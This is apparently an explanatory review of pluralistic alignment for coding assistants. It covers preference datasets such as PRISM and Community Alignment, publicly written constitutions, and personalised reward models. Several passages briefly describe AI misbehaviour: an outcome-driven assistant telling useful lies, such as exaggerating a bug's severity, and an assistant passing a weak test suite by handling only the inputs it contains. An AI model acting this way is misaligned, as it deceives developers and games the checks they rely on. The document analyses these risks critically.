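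In the download example, 60 developers want the version that uses an outside library and 40 want the one that uses only the standard library. An Overton assistant would show both versions and explain the drawbacks of each. A steerable assistant would write the outside-library version for a project that allows new libraries and the standard-library version for a project that doesn't. A distributional assistant would write the outside-library version 60 percent of the time.

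The Overton goal depends on what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it, and designers may add restrictions such as safety. They suggest finding these answers by surveying people, grouping similar responses and dropping those with too little support. Support alone is a poor test for code because the developers who labelled CodePrefBench usually missed vulnerabilities, so an insecure answer could easily pass a survey. Tests and security analysis can remove such answers first, and the survey can then be used for matters like structure and dependencies.

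Showing several answers also takes space, which a chat about program design has but an autocomplete suggestion does not. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a view that ordinary training already provides some Overton pluralism, because long chatbot answers tend to include several perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues are less sure, since people also like assertive answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model directly for Overton pluralism, whereas an earlier system merged the outputs of several community-specific models.

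Sorensen and colleagues recommend the distributional goal for simulating a population, for instance to test a survey, and advise against it where a model's behaviour needs tight control. A shared codebase needs such control, so the goal suits the assistant much less well than it suits the general preference model, which should match the population's split.

Steering is the most useful of the three for the assistant itself, since a project's rules and existing code often supply the viewpoint. But it is easy to overestimate how well a model has adopted that viewpoint. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the steerable goal to organizations with different decision policies. In one domain, models had similar output accuracy but differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organization's. Suppose a team forbids new libraries unless its security group has approved them. An assistant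 that never adds a library would agree with most of the team's past decisions without applying the rule. To detect this, an evaluator needs cases with approved libraries, where applying the rule and never adding a library lead to different code.

### How far trained models narrow the range

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that standard alignment makes models less distributional, meaning less likely to give each answer as often as people do. Pretraining rewards a model for giving each answer about as often as it appears in the text, whereas preference training rewards it for giving the answers that score highest. The researchers tested models before and after alignment on multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and on a 120-question personality test. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance between each model's answers and people's, where zero means identical distributions.

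| Model | US opinions, before | US opinions, after | Personality, before | Personality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Alpaca version | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA, Tulu version | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA2, 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA2, 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma, 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Alignment moved the models away from people's answers in every case except GPT-3 on the personality test, and Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that the two GPT-3 models were versions of the same model. For comparison, the distance between American and Japanese respondents was 0.26, so every model was a poor match for Americans even before alignment. The results also don't isolate the effect of preference training, because Alpaca, for example, had only supervised fine-tuning.

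The models in that test are now old, but a larger and more recent study also found a narrow range. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totaling 15,000 people. Participants saw everyday chatbot requests, such as for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers. Three came from a set the researchers had hand-picked to differ in values, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. The analysis used two scales from research on world values, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression.

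In every country, people's choices varied widely on both scales. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the scales. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that contained only 41 percent of people's scores. Setting the models to choose words more randomly did not reliably widen the range of their scores.

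This study compared finished models, so it can't show which stage of training made them alike. Its results also don't apply directly to code, where a narrow range of outputs is welcome if it means that all the models write correct programs. The same design could test whether coding models have also converged on, for example, one amount of commenting.

### PRISM and the choice of people

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to record who gave each piece of feedback. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific. The British and American samples matched census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and quotas elsewhere gave each world region similar representation.

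Participants first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. They then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something connected with their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Kirk and colleagues told the models to limit answers to 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings.

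No model was the favorite of most people. When American participants rated the most popular model alongside three random others, they rated it highest 45 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. Groups of 100 American men tended to choose models that the whole American sample liked less than those chosen by representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white Americans did slightly better than representative groups by the average rating of the whole sample, but left non-white participants worse off, which a company that checked only average satisfaction would have missed. The same could happen if web developers chose an assistant that firmware developers also have to use.

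The qualities that PRISM participants called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer, so asking developers what they value is no substitute for showing them code. Model rankings also changed with the subject of the conversation, and GPT models ranked much lower than on Chatbot Arena. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because Chatbot Arena has a larger share of coding and other practical requests. Training a preference model for code on data like PRISM's would therefore be unwise. However, PRISM links every rating to a profile, which is worth copying because with most code datasets, researchers can't tell whether two conflicting choices came from people in different situations.

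### Varied people need varied answers

Recruiting different people is not enough if all the candidate answers are alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a loss. Some users would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if every candidate is secular, the dataset cannot capture that difference. Similarly, if an assistant always uses the outside library, the choices of the 40 developers who avoid such libraries would only show which library-based version they dislike less.

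Zhang and colleagues propose having a model write all the candidate answers together, with an instruction to represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely. When four candidates were sampled independently, at least one reflected traditional values in 15 percent of cases and security values in 30 percent. Writing the candidates together raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent.

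The researchers then tested whether varied candidate responses help a model learn a preference. Using PRISM's opening messages, they had a GPT-4o judge pick the candidate closer to a given value and trained models on its choices. When the candidates were drawn independently, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time. When one model wrote varied candidates, the win rate rose to around 70 to 90 percent. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied candidates make a preference learnable, but not how much people would like the trained models' responses.

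Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. They hired annotators in the same five countries as the survey through a data-labelling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. Annotators chose the best of four answers to both preset requests and their own, and continued each conversation for two to four turns. They explained 44 percent of their choices in writing.

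| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| People judging the same request | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 requests |
| First candidate answers | From up to four different models | Three varied answers and one default answer |

The overlap between annotators lets researchers measure disagreement directly, though ten people give only a rough estimate. If 65 percent of a population prefers one of two answers, a random group of ten will have no majority for it about a quarter of the time.

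For code researchers, the most useful idea in this work is probably to generate varied candidates. A model could write four solutions that differ in dependencies, structure and documentation, and tests could remove any that fail. But asking for variety could also add answers like the clumsy C in the download example, whose share of the sample decided whether A or B ranked first. A team that still intends to fit one pooled reward model should therefore check whether its ranking stays the same when the mix of candidates changes.

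### Principles chosen by public vote

Two AI companies have asked the public about general principles as well as particular answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model using feedback based on a written list of principles, called a constitution. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) worked with Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to have the public write such a constitution.

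The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative in age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform for large group discussions, to vote on statements about how an AI should behave. After voting on 30, they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants contributed 1,127 more. Moderators then removed duplicates, hateful or irrelevant statements, and requests that training could not fulfil, which left 275 statements.

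To choose among these, Huang and colleagues first grouped participants by their voting patterns, which produced two groups. They then calculated each statement's group-aware consensus, the product of the probabilities that a random member of each group agrees with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

In a hypothetical vote, 95 percent of the 60 developers who like outside libraries and 30 percent of the 40 who avoid them agree that the assistant may add any well-maintained library. This statement has 69 percent support overall but a consensus score of only 0.29. A second statement, that the assistant must announce every library it adds, has 86 percent support in each group and scores 0.74.

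Huang and colleagues accepted statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest accepted score was about 0.72, which a statement gets if 85 percent of each of two groups agree with it. With three groups and the same level of agreement, it would score only 0.61, so the way the software divides people into groups affects which principles pass.

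*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly answers this objection, because a large majority can't outvote a group that strongly disagrees, but it protects only minorities that the software identifies as a group. If a tenth of each group rejects a statement and everyone else accepts it, the score is 0.81 and the statement passes. Developers who use screen readers could lose a vote on code formatting this way.

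The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public version showed less social bias on a test covering nine dimensions, and the two performed equally well in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public version tended to reframe the question positively rather than refuse. These differences fit the two constitutions, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how well such a model follows any specific principle.

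A software team could vote on its assistant's rules in the same way, and many rules would be easier to check. For example, a script can count how often the assistant adds a library without announcing it. But votes on vaguer rules would hide disagreement. Nearly every developer may agree that code should have comments where it isn't obvious, but disagree about almost every function. Developers would therefore need to compare actual code as well as vote on principles.

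### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a different procedure, which begins with examples. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each request, and explained their choices. As in Community Alignment, three answers represented different realistic opinions and the fourth was a default, here from GPT-4o. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec.

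A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. It also depends on how one model applies the Model Spec, which is ambiguous.

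OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model drafted changes and tested whether they brought the ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The second approach revealed subtler points, but it would be hard to use with many more participants.

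OpenAI then decided which proposals to accept, weighing them against its safety policy and the practical limits of its products. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified the rules on political content for broad audiences but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica. The immediate result was a revised document rather than a retrained model, and participants did not review the final proposals. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research, so the project offers little guidance for a population split 60 to 40.

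Its automated test would work well for a coding style guide. A team could have a model rank past pairs of solutions using the current guide, change a rule, and see whether the new ranking agrees better with its developers' choices. The team should check the result on pairs that weren't used to draft the change, since a model could otherwise write rules that fit a few odd cases.

### Whether preferences are the right target

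All of these projects assume that an AI system should follow people's preferences once they are properly collected. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that assumption, along with the ideas that preferences adequately represent human values and that rationality means satisfying them. They argue that an AI system should instead meet standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards.

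Applied to code, this would mean different standards for different tasks. An assistant that reviews code should report a serious fault even if the author would rather not hear about it, while one that completes a line should usually follow the author's style. Probably the most serious gap in developer feedback is that it omits people who have a stake in the code but never use the assistant, such as customers whose data a program stores. They don't vote on the assistant's suggestions or accept them, so even a perfect model of developers' preferences would leave them out.

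However, role standards leave many choices open. A standard for reviewers can require them to report security faults, but is unlikely to settle whether one eight-line function is better than three small ones. Preferences remain useful for such choices, and people will also draw on their preferences when they negotiate a standard.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object to preferences for another reason. They argue that even coherent and locally accepted preferences can greatly harm a society, and that a negotiation among people with harmful values may endorse those values. They would make competence the objective, meaning that the system solves the user's actual problem, as judged by results rather than by a rater's satisfaction. They treat accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints that the system may not trade for better results, and say it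 should refuse a request if no answer satisfies them all.

Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a constraint because a system that pursued only good outcomes would learn to tell useful lies. For example, a coding assistant might exaggerate a bug's severity to make a developer fix it. They also warn that raters without enough expertise reward a code review that sounds right over one that would survive expert scrutiny.

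Supporters of pluralism can reply that they already set limits, as Sorensen and colleagues do by restricting the Overton goal to reasonable answers. Kazeev and Phan agree but think the field treats such limits as secondary. They accept pluralism about language, conventions, defaults for missing context, and legitimate trade-offs between values. Most disagreements about commenting, modularity and libraries fall into these categories, so the two positions are closer on code than they appear.

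Another objection is that the constraints reflect a particular culture. This objection is weaker for code, because a program's running time or its output on a given input doesn't depend on who is judging. But people write the tests, and if a request is ambiguous, the tests check for one reading of it. An assistant can also pass a weak test suite by handling only the inputs it contains. Maintainability is even harder to measure. A team could count the faults found over the next year, or the hours needed to change the code, but the results would arrive too late for most training, and teams would weigh them differently.

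### Projects and roles instead of demographics

Researchers who study values have good reason to recruit by country, age and gender, but these traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, even in ordinary chat. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Partly for this reason, the researchers prefer to learn several reward functions without predefined groups.

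For code, the project and the developer's role are likely to matter more than age or nationality. A ban on new libraries, for instance, applies to everyone on a team. A dataset should therefore cover many kinds of project and role, and may need to over-represent rare ones. If 2 percent of developers write firmware, a representative sample of 1,500 will include only about 30 of them.

Unlike demographic groups, these groups depend on the task, since the same developer can want different code for different projects. The assistant can therefore often find the relevant facts in the files without knowing anything about the developer. Personal traits still matter in some cases, such as which language a developer reads comments in or whether they use a screen reader. The assistant also can't use shared files to distinguish two colleagues with different tastes.

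## Preference models that represent different developers

Two colleagues can share a project, a codebase and a set of rules and still want different code. A pooled reward model can't represent this, because it gives each answer one score. Some alternatives describe how a population splits over an answer without identifying who is on which side. Others link each person's choices, so they can predict what a particular developer will want.

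### A spread of scores for each answer

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains on ordinary preference pairs and needs no record of who made them. The model returns a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In a simple version, this is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The predicted chance that a developer prefers $y$ to $z$ is the chance that a random draw for $y$ is higher than one for $z$:

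$$P(y \succ z) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_y-\mu_z}{\sqrt{s_y^2+s_z^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

In the download example, where 60 developers put A first and 40 put it last, giving each option a single score cannot match all three pairwise results, but giving each a distribution of scores can come very close. Suppose A has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, while B and C have means of 0.01 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.002. The model then predicts that about 60 percent of developers prefer A to B, about 60 percent prefer A to C, and nearly all prefer B to C.

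A's wide spread is a sign that developers differ on something missing from the input. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest using such signs to detect hidden context and to train the assistant more cautiously. For example, an assistant that maximises the average score would write A, but one that maximises the 10th percentile would write B, which scores about 0.01 there compared with about −1.03 for A.

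The model still can't predict which developers dislike A. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested it on two simulated users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty. It predicted 49.6 percent of their choices correctly, and a pooled model predicted 49.8 percent. Neither could have done much better, because the test included only pairs on which the users disagreed and neither model's input identified the user.

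### A few rewards that reproduce the split

Halpern and colleagues (2025) represent a population with an ensemble, which is a small set of reward functions whose weights add up to one. To predict the share of people who prefer one answer to another, they add up the weights of the functions that score the first answer higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if the predicted shares match the real ones. Two functions are enough for the download example, one with weight 0.6 that ranks A over B over C and one with weight 0.4 that ranks B over C over A.

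Training needs several people's votes on each pair, but not their identities. The first reward model learns to predict the share of votes for each answer. Each further model learns to predict the error that remains, and after each step the procedure resets the weights to minimise the average squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p - p)^2\right]$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted share and $p$ the observed one.

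A small ensemble can work for the same reason a small poll can. If $k$ functions came from randomly chosen developers, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most $1/(4k)$, or about 0.03 for eight functions. But Halpern and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfect ensemble, even for a single request with known shares.

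Tests of the training method on four datasets used up to eight reward models built from Llama-3-8B. Ensembles of two to four models already had a lower error than any single deterministic reward could achieve, and the gains mostly levelled off at around six models.

That comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because a deterministic reward predicts that everyone prefers the same answer. In the download example, always predicting the majority's choice gives an average squared error of 0.107. The pooled Bradley-Terry model's probabilities give an error of only 0.031, even though the model ranks A and B in the wrong order. The case for the ensemble is stronger when the rewards will be used to train assistants, because training a separate assistant on each reward keeps both A and B available.

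Pairwise votes still don't show how each person's preferences are linked. In the earlier team, all six orders of short, medium and heavily documented code are equally common. An ensemble could match every pairwise result from that team with two opposite rankings, neither of which puts the medium version first, although a third of the team does.

The ensemble can serve the Overton, steerable or distributional goal, but steering requires information about each project that the votes don't contain.

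### Strong and weak preferences in the same direction

MixDPO keeps a different kind of variation. In DPO, the number $\beta$ determines how sharply the predicted choice responds to a difference in implied reward, and it is the same for every comparison. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace it with a random draw from a distribution that they fit along with the assistant. The input is still a set of preference pairs with no identities, and the loss for each pair is

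$$-\ln \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ measures how much more the assistant has come to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one since the start of training.

Suppose $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, with an average of 0.1. The assistant strongly favours one answer and a developer chooses the other, so $\Delta$ is −20. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, the predicted probability of that choice is 12 percent. With the mixture, it is 21 percent, and training on the choice changes the assistant about a quarter as much. This is because the mixture can explain the choice as a weak preference instead of strong evidence against what the assistant has learned.

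The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each model's answer after preference training to its answer before, on 425 requests from each dataset. Anthropic HH, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, comes from a narrower group of people than PRISM and Community Alignment.

| Dataset and base model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
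| PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

Only five of the twelve differences from DPO are statistically significant. Three are gains, all with Pythia, and two are large losses for the gamma version on Anthropic HH. The log-normal version looks safer and added only about 2 percent to training time.

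Since $\beta$ is always positive, the model predicts that everyone leans towards the same answer, some more strongly than others. Imai and colleagues describe this as variation in how people respond to a shared idea of quality. The model doesn't fit the download example, where 40 developers avoid outside libraries altogether. If it scored A above B, it would treat their choices of B as weak preferences for A.

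### What a newcomer's first choice reveals

Predicting what one developer wants requires evidence from that developer, but even a single choice can be informative. Suppose people report their true preference 90 percent of the time, and a newcomer to the download example prefers A to B. The chance that the newcomer belongs to the group of 60 rises from 0.6 to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.54}{0.58} \approx 0.93$$

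If the newcomer had chosen B, the probability that they belong to the larger group would have dropped to 0.14. If mistakes are independent, a second choice of A, this time over C, would raise the probability to 0.99, but a choice of C over A would return it to 0.6. Without any questions, guessing the larger group is right 60 percent of the time. The best guess is right 90 percent of the time after one question and 97 percent after three.

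Asking a new developer to choose between B and C doesn't help identify their group, because both groups prefer B and are equally likely to choose it. Questions that divide developers are more informative, so the contested pairs that CodePrefBench discarded would have been the most useful to show a newcomer.

The calculation takes the groups and their preferences as known. In practice, a model has to learn them from many people's choices.

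### Inferring a hidden profile

Variational preference learning, the method that Poddar and colleagues proposed, does this without defining groups in advance. Its input is a small set of comparisons by the same person. One network, the encoder, turns them into a probability distribution over a list of numbers, $z$, which summarises that person's preferences. A reward model then scores each new answer using both the answer and a draw of $z$. Training maximises

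$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\ln\sigma\big(r(y_c,z)-r(y_r,z)\big)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers, $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p$ is a fixed starting distribution. The first term rewards correct predictions. The second keeps the profile close to the starting distribution unless the person's choices justify moving it.

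Poddar and colleagues simulated test users with UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers separately on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each user always chose the answer that scored higher on one quality. The table shows the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Test | Pooled | Distributional | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, GPT-2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
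| Two users, Llama 2 7B | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |
| Four users, GPT-2 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

The model could identify a user from two to eight earlier choices, but its gain over the pooled model was much smaller with four users than with two. It still beat the other models when the researchers flipped a quarter of those choices. When they flipped half, the choices carried no information, and the model did no better than the pooled one.

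The encoder's uncertainty also helps choose questions. In simulated robot tasks, selecting the comparisons expected to reveal the most about $z$ achieved the same performance with half as many questions. In the download example, this method would choose A against B and never B against C.

The simulated users were far more consistent than real developers, and the earlier choices came from a fixed pool of questions. Bose, Xiong and colleagues, who published a competing method in 2025, argue that methods of this kind need a lot of data from each person and generalise poorly to new users who have given little feedback.

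### Ideal points

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents a person's taste as an ideal point in the same space as the answers, and the person tends to prefer whichever answer is closer to that point. This can represent a developer who likes moderate commenting best, heavy next and none least, which no linear reward on the amount of commenting can do. For example, if none, moderate and heavy are 0, 1 and 2 and the developer's ideal is 1.2, then moderate is 0.2 away, heavy is 0.8 away and none is 1.2 away.

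The training data must link each comparison to a person. PAL learns a few typical ideal points, called prototypes, and describes each person $i$ as a weighted average of them. For an ideal point $a_i$ and a learned map $f$, the predicted chance of preferring $y$ to $z$ increases with

$$\|f(z)-f(a_i)\|^2-\|f(y)-f(a_i)\|^2$$

Training fits the map, the prototypes and everyone's weights together. For a newcomer, it fixes the map and prototypes and fits only the weights.

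PAL predicted the preferences of artificial users with clearly different interests almost perfectly, given enough comparisons and prototypes. But representing different people barely helped it predict real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. It predicted 59.3 percent of these choices correctly with one prototype, 59.7 percent with five and 59.5 percent with ten.

Chen and colleagues attribute this result to the data, because the annotators had followed strict criteria and the people who collected the data had kept only annotators who agreed with them often enough. Later figures from Halpern and colleagues fit this explanation. In their sample of Reddit summary comparisons, the majority averaged 84 percent of the votes, compared with 63 percent in MultiPref, their most divided dataset. Another possible reason is too little data per person, since in PAL's simulations extra prototypes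 could make predictions worse when each person supplied few comparisons.

CodeUltraFeedback's guidelines for its AI judge hid differences in preferences about code. Guidelines for human annotators could do the same, and no later model can recover the hidden differences. A team that wants to learn about these differences should ask developers which version of the code they would choose for a described project.

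### Shared rewards and personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a simpler structure. Their model scores each answer on several learned scales, and a person's reward is a weighted average of those scores. For person $i$ with weights $w_i$ and $n_i$ comparisons, the training objective is

$$\min_{R,\,w}\;\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} -\ln\sigma\Big(w_i^{\top}\big(R(x_j,y_{c,j})-R(x_j,y_{r,j})\big)\Big)$$

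where $R$ returns the list of shared scores for a request $x$ and an answer. Dividing by $n_i$ gives each person equal influence, so developers who generate the most events don't dominate.

A new developer's choices determine only the weights on the shared scales. The weights must be nonnegative and add up to one, so with five scales only four weights need to be estimated. Training fits the scales, which have no names, to developers' choices, so a team doesn't have to decide in advance that brevity or documentation matters.

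A developer's weights describe how much each scale counts towards their preferences, not the probability that they belong to a group. Suppose one scale gives A and B scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 2. A developer with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives A a score of 1.4 and B a score of 1.3, and so chooses A over B only about 52 percent of the time. Asking more questions would confirm that this developer has mixed tastes, whereas a 0.7 probability of belonging to the first group would move towards 0 or 1.

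Bose and colleagues report that their approach makes better predictions than earlier methods for people outside the training data. They add that makers can combine it with existing methods that train one assistant for each scale and blend those assistants for any set of weights, so they don't have to train one for every user.

The fixed scales limit what the model can learn from a newcomer's choices. If nobody in the training data used a screen reader, the model may lack a scale that gives high scores to code that is easy to follow by ear. A developer who needs such code could then supply hundreds of comparisons, but no set of weights would describe them accurately unless the shared scales also changed.

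### Explanations for novices and experts

Most of these experiments used chatbot answers, images or robots. *Beyond Correct Patches* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies code repair, though it focuses more on the explanations that accompany a repair than on the style of the code. Its method, DPO-f+, starts from written profiles of novice and experienced developers. Both profiles use the same seven criteria, including conciseness, completeness and ease of understanding, but describe them differently. For example, an explanation for a novice should use simple words and small steps, while one for an experienced developer should contain little prose and mention trade-offs.

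For the novice version, the researchers made altered copies of programs that 53 beginners had written for three exercises. Three language models then explained and repaired the programs. GPT-4 scored each response against the novice criteria, and a response counted as preferred if its code passed all the tests and its average score was at least 4 out of 5. This produced 6,284 preference pairs, which reflect the profile and GPT-4's scores rather than developers' choices.

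The training loss adds a separate reward model's score to the usual DPO comparison. In the published formula, this makes clear wins count less than near-ties, because the added score already lowers the loss on clear wins. At the start of training, a pair with an added margin of 2 changes the model about a quarter as much as a pair with no added margin. Fang and colleagues write that clear wins count more, so either their implementation differs from the formula or the method's gains have another cause.

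In the main human study, 200 developers each compared explanations from the original model, ordinary DPO and DPO-f+ for 20 faulty programs. They chose DPO-f+ 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 23.1 percent for DPO and 22.6 percent for the original. Beginners preferred it in 71.5 percent of comparisons and experts in 73.0 percent. (These figures must count something other than the three-way choices, since all four experience groups were above 61 percent.)

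All the explanations followed the novice profile, yet the 17 experts liked them as much as the 90 beginners did. The method may have produced better explanations for everyone. To show that fitting the profile matters, researchers would have to give novices and experts explanations written for each profile and find that each group prefers its own. Fang and colleagues also trained a version for the experienced profile, but tested it only with automatic measures because recruits would have struggled to judge repairs to large projects.

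### Learning a style or reading it

Developers can also tell an assistant what they want. Many coding assistants read a text file of instructions that a team keeps with its code, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. One line, such as "use only the standard library unless a maintainer approves", settles the choice between A and B. It also applies to requests for which the assistant has seen no developer choices, and it includes an exception that a model might need many examples to learn.

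An instruction file states preferences directly, usually the team's rather than one person's. Team members can read it, argue about it and change it, and its history shows who changed it and when, none of which is true of a list of learned weights. The file also stays with the project, which suits preferences that depend more on the project than on the developer.

But people can't write down everything they want, and PRISM's participants often gave reasons for their choices that differed from what they had said was important. Instructions can also be vague or out of date, and an assistant might not follow them reliably. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that models often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers when told to adopt a group's viewpoint. That is a bigger problem for an instruction like "write like a senior engineer" than for one that bans new libraries.

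The absence of a rule is only weak evidence of which group a project belongs to. Suppose a written ban on new libraries exists in half of the projects in the group of 40 and 1 percent of those in the group of 60. If a project has no such ban, the chance that it belongs to the larger group rises only from 60 to 75 percent. One choice between A and B would be more informative.

The assistant can therefore combine written rules with learning, following the file where it is clear and using past choices for matters it doesn't cover. If developers keep deleting documentation that the file requires, the assistant could propose changing the rule and let the team decide. It shouldn't quietly stop writing the documentation, because the rule may exist for colleagues who read the code later.

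### Testing on people and on splits

Splitting comparisons at random into training and test data puts the same developers in both, so the test measures how well a model predicts new choices by developers it was trained on. To test the model on new developers, evaluators must keep some developers out of training entirely. They can then report how accurately the model predicts each new developer's choices after seeing zero, one, five and twenty of that developer's other choices. They can also hold out whole projects, so that the model can't succeed just by having learned the preferences of a new developer's colleagues.

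A comparison of personal and pooled preference models should include a pooled model that can read the project's files and instructions. Otherwise, a personal model may look better because it learned a project rule, such as a ban on new libraries, that the assistant could have read.

An overall average can hide failures in small groups. Suppose one group supplies 90 percent of the comparisons. A model that is right 80 percent of the time for that group and 50 percent of the time for everyone else has an overall accuracy of 77 percent. Giving both groups equal weight reduces this to 65 percent. Imai and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordinary DPO, which tended to fit preferences less well for education groups with few comparisons.

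Evaluators should test a model of the population by the squared error between predicted and observed shares. If 60 percent prefer A to B, predictions of 60 and 99 percent both identify the majority's choice, but only the first describes the population. Even a perfect prediction will have some error, because a small sample of voters usually doesn't match the population exactly. With $n$ voters and a true share of $p$, this unavoidable error averages $p(1-p)/n$. For a true share of 65 percent and four voters, it is about 0.057, while the total error for a model that predicts 100 percent averages about 0.18. Evaluators can estimate the unavoidable error from the votes on each pair by multiplying the two observed shares and dividing by $n-1$.

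Predicting choices between existing answers doesn't show that a personalised assistant writes better code for anyone. Bose and colleagues point out that the people in a stored dataset aren't available to judge new answers, and that the language models often used in their place tend to favour majority tastes. The most convincing test would have the same developers compare code written for their own profile with code written for someone else's, without knowing which is which.

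### What personal models cost

Developers with unusual preferences have to supply more evidence. Suppose only 2 percent of developers have a certain preference, and people again report their true preference 90 percent of the time. After one choice that fits this preference, there is a 16 percent chance that a newcomer has it. The chance rises to 62 percent after two such choices and 94 percent after three. In the download example, one choice of A raised the chance to 93 percent for a member of the larger group. Copilot Arena's users cast an average of seven votes each, so a developer with several unusual preferences could easily leave before the model has learned them.

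Personal models also require companies to link choices to the people who made them. The resulting profile might reveal how experienced a developer is, or that they use a screen reader, even if nobody asked. A developer's small set of weights could stay on their machine while the company supplies the shared scales, but training those scales still requires linked choices from many people. Pairwise-calibrated ensembles don't need linked records, and instruction files can describe a project without describing anyone who works on it.

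A personal model may also make poor habits harder to break. If a developer often accepts database queries that contain raw user input, and the model learns this as a stylistic preference, the developer will get more of these queries unless security checks remove them first.

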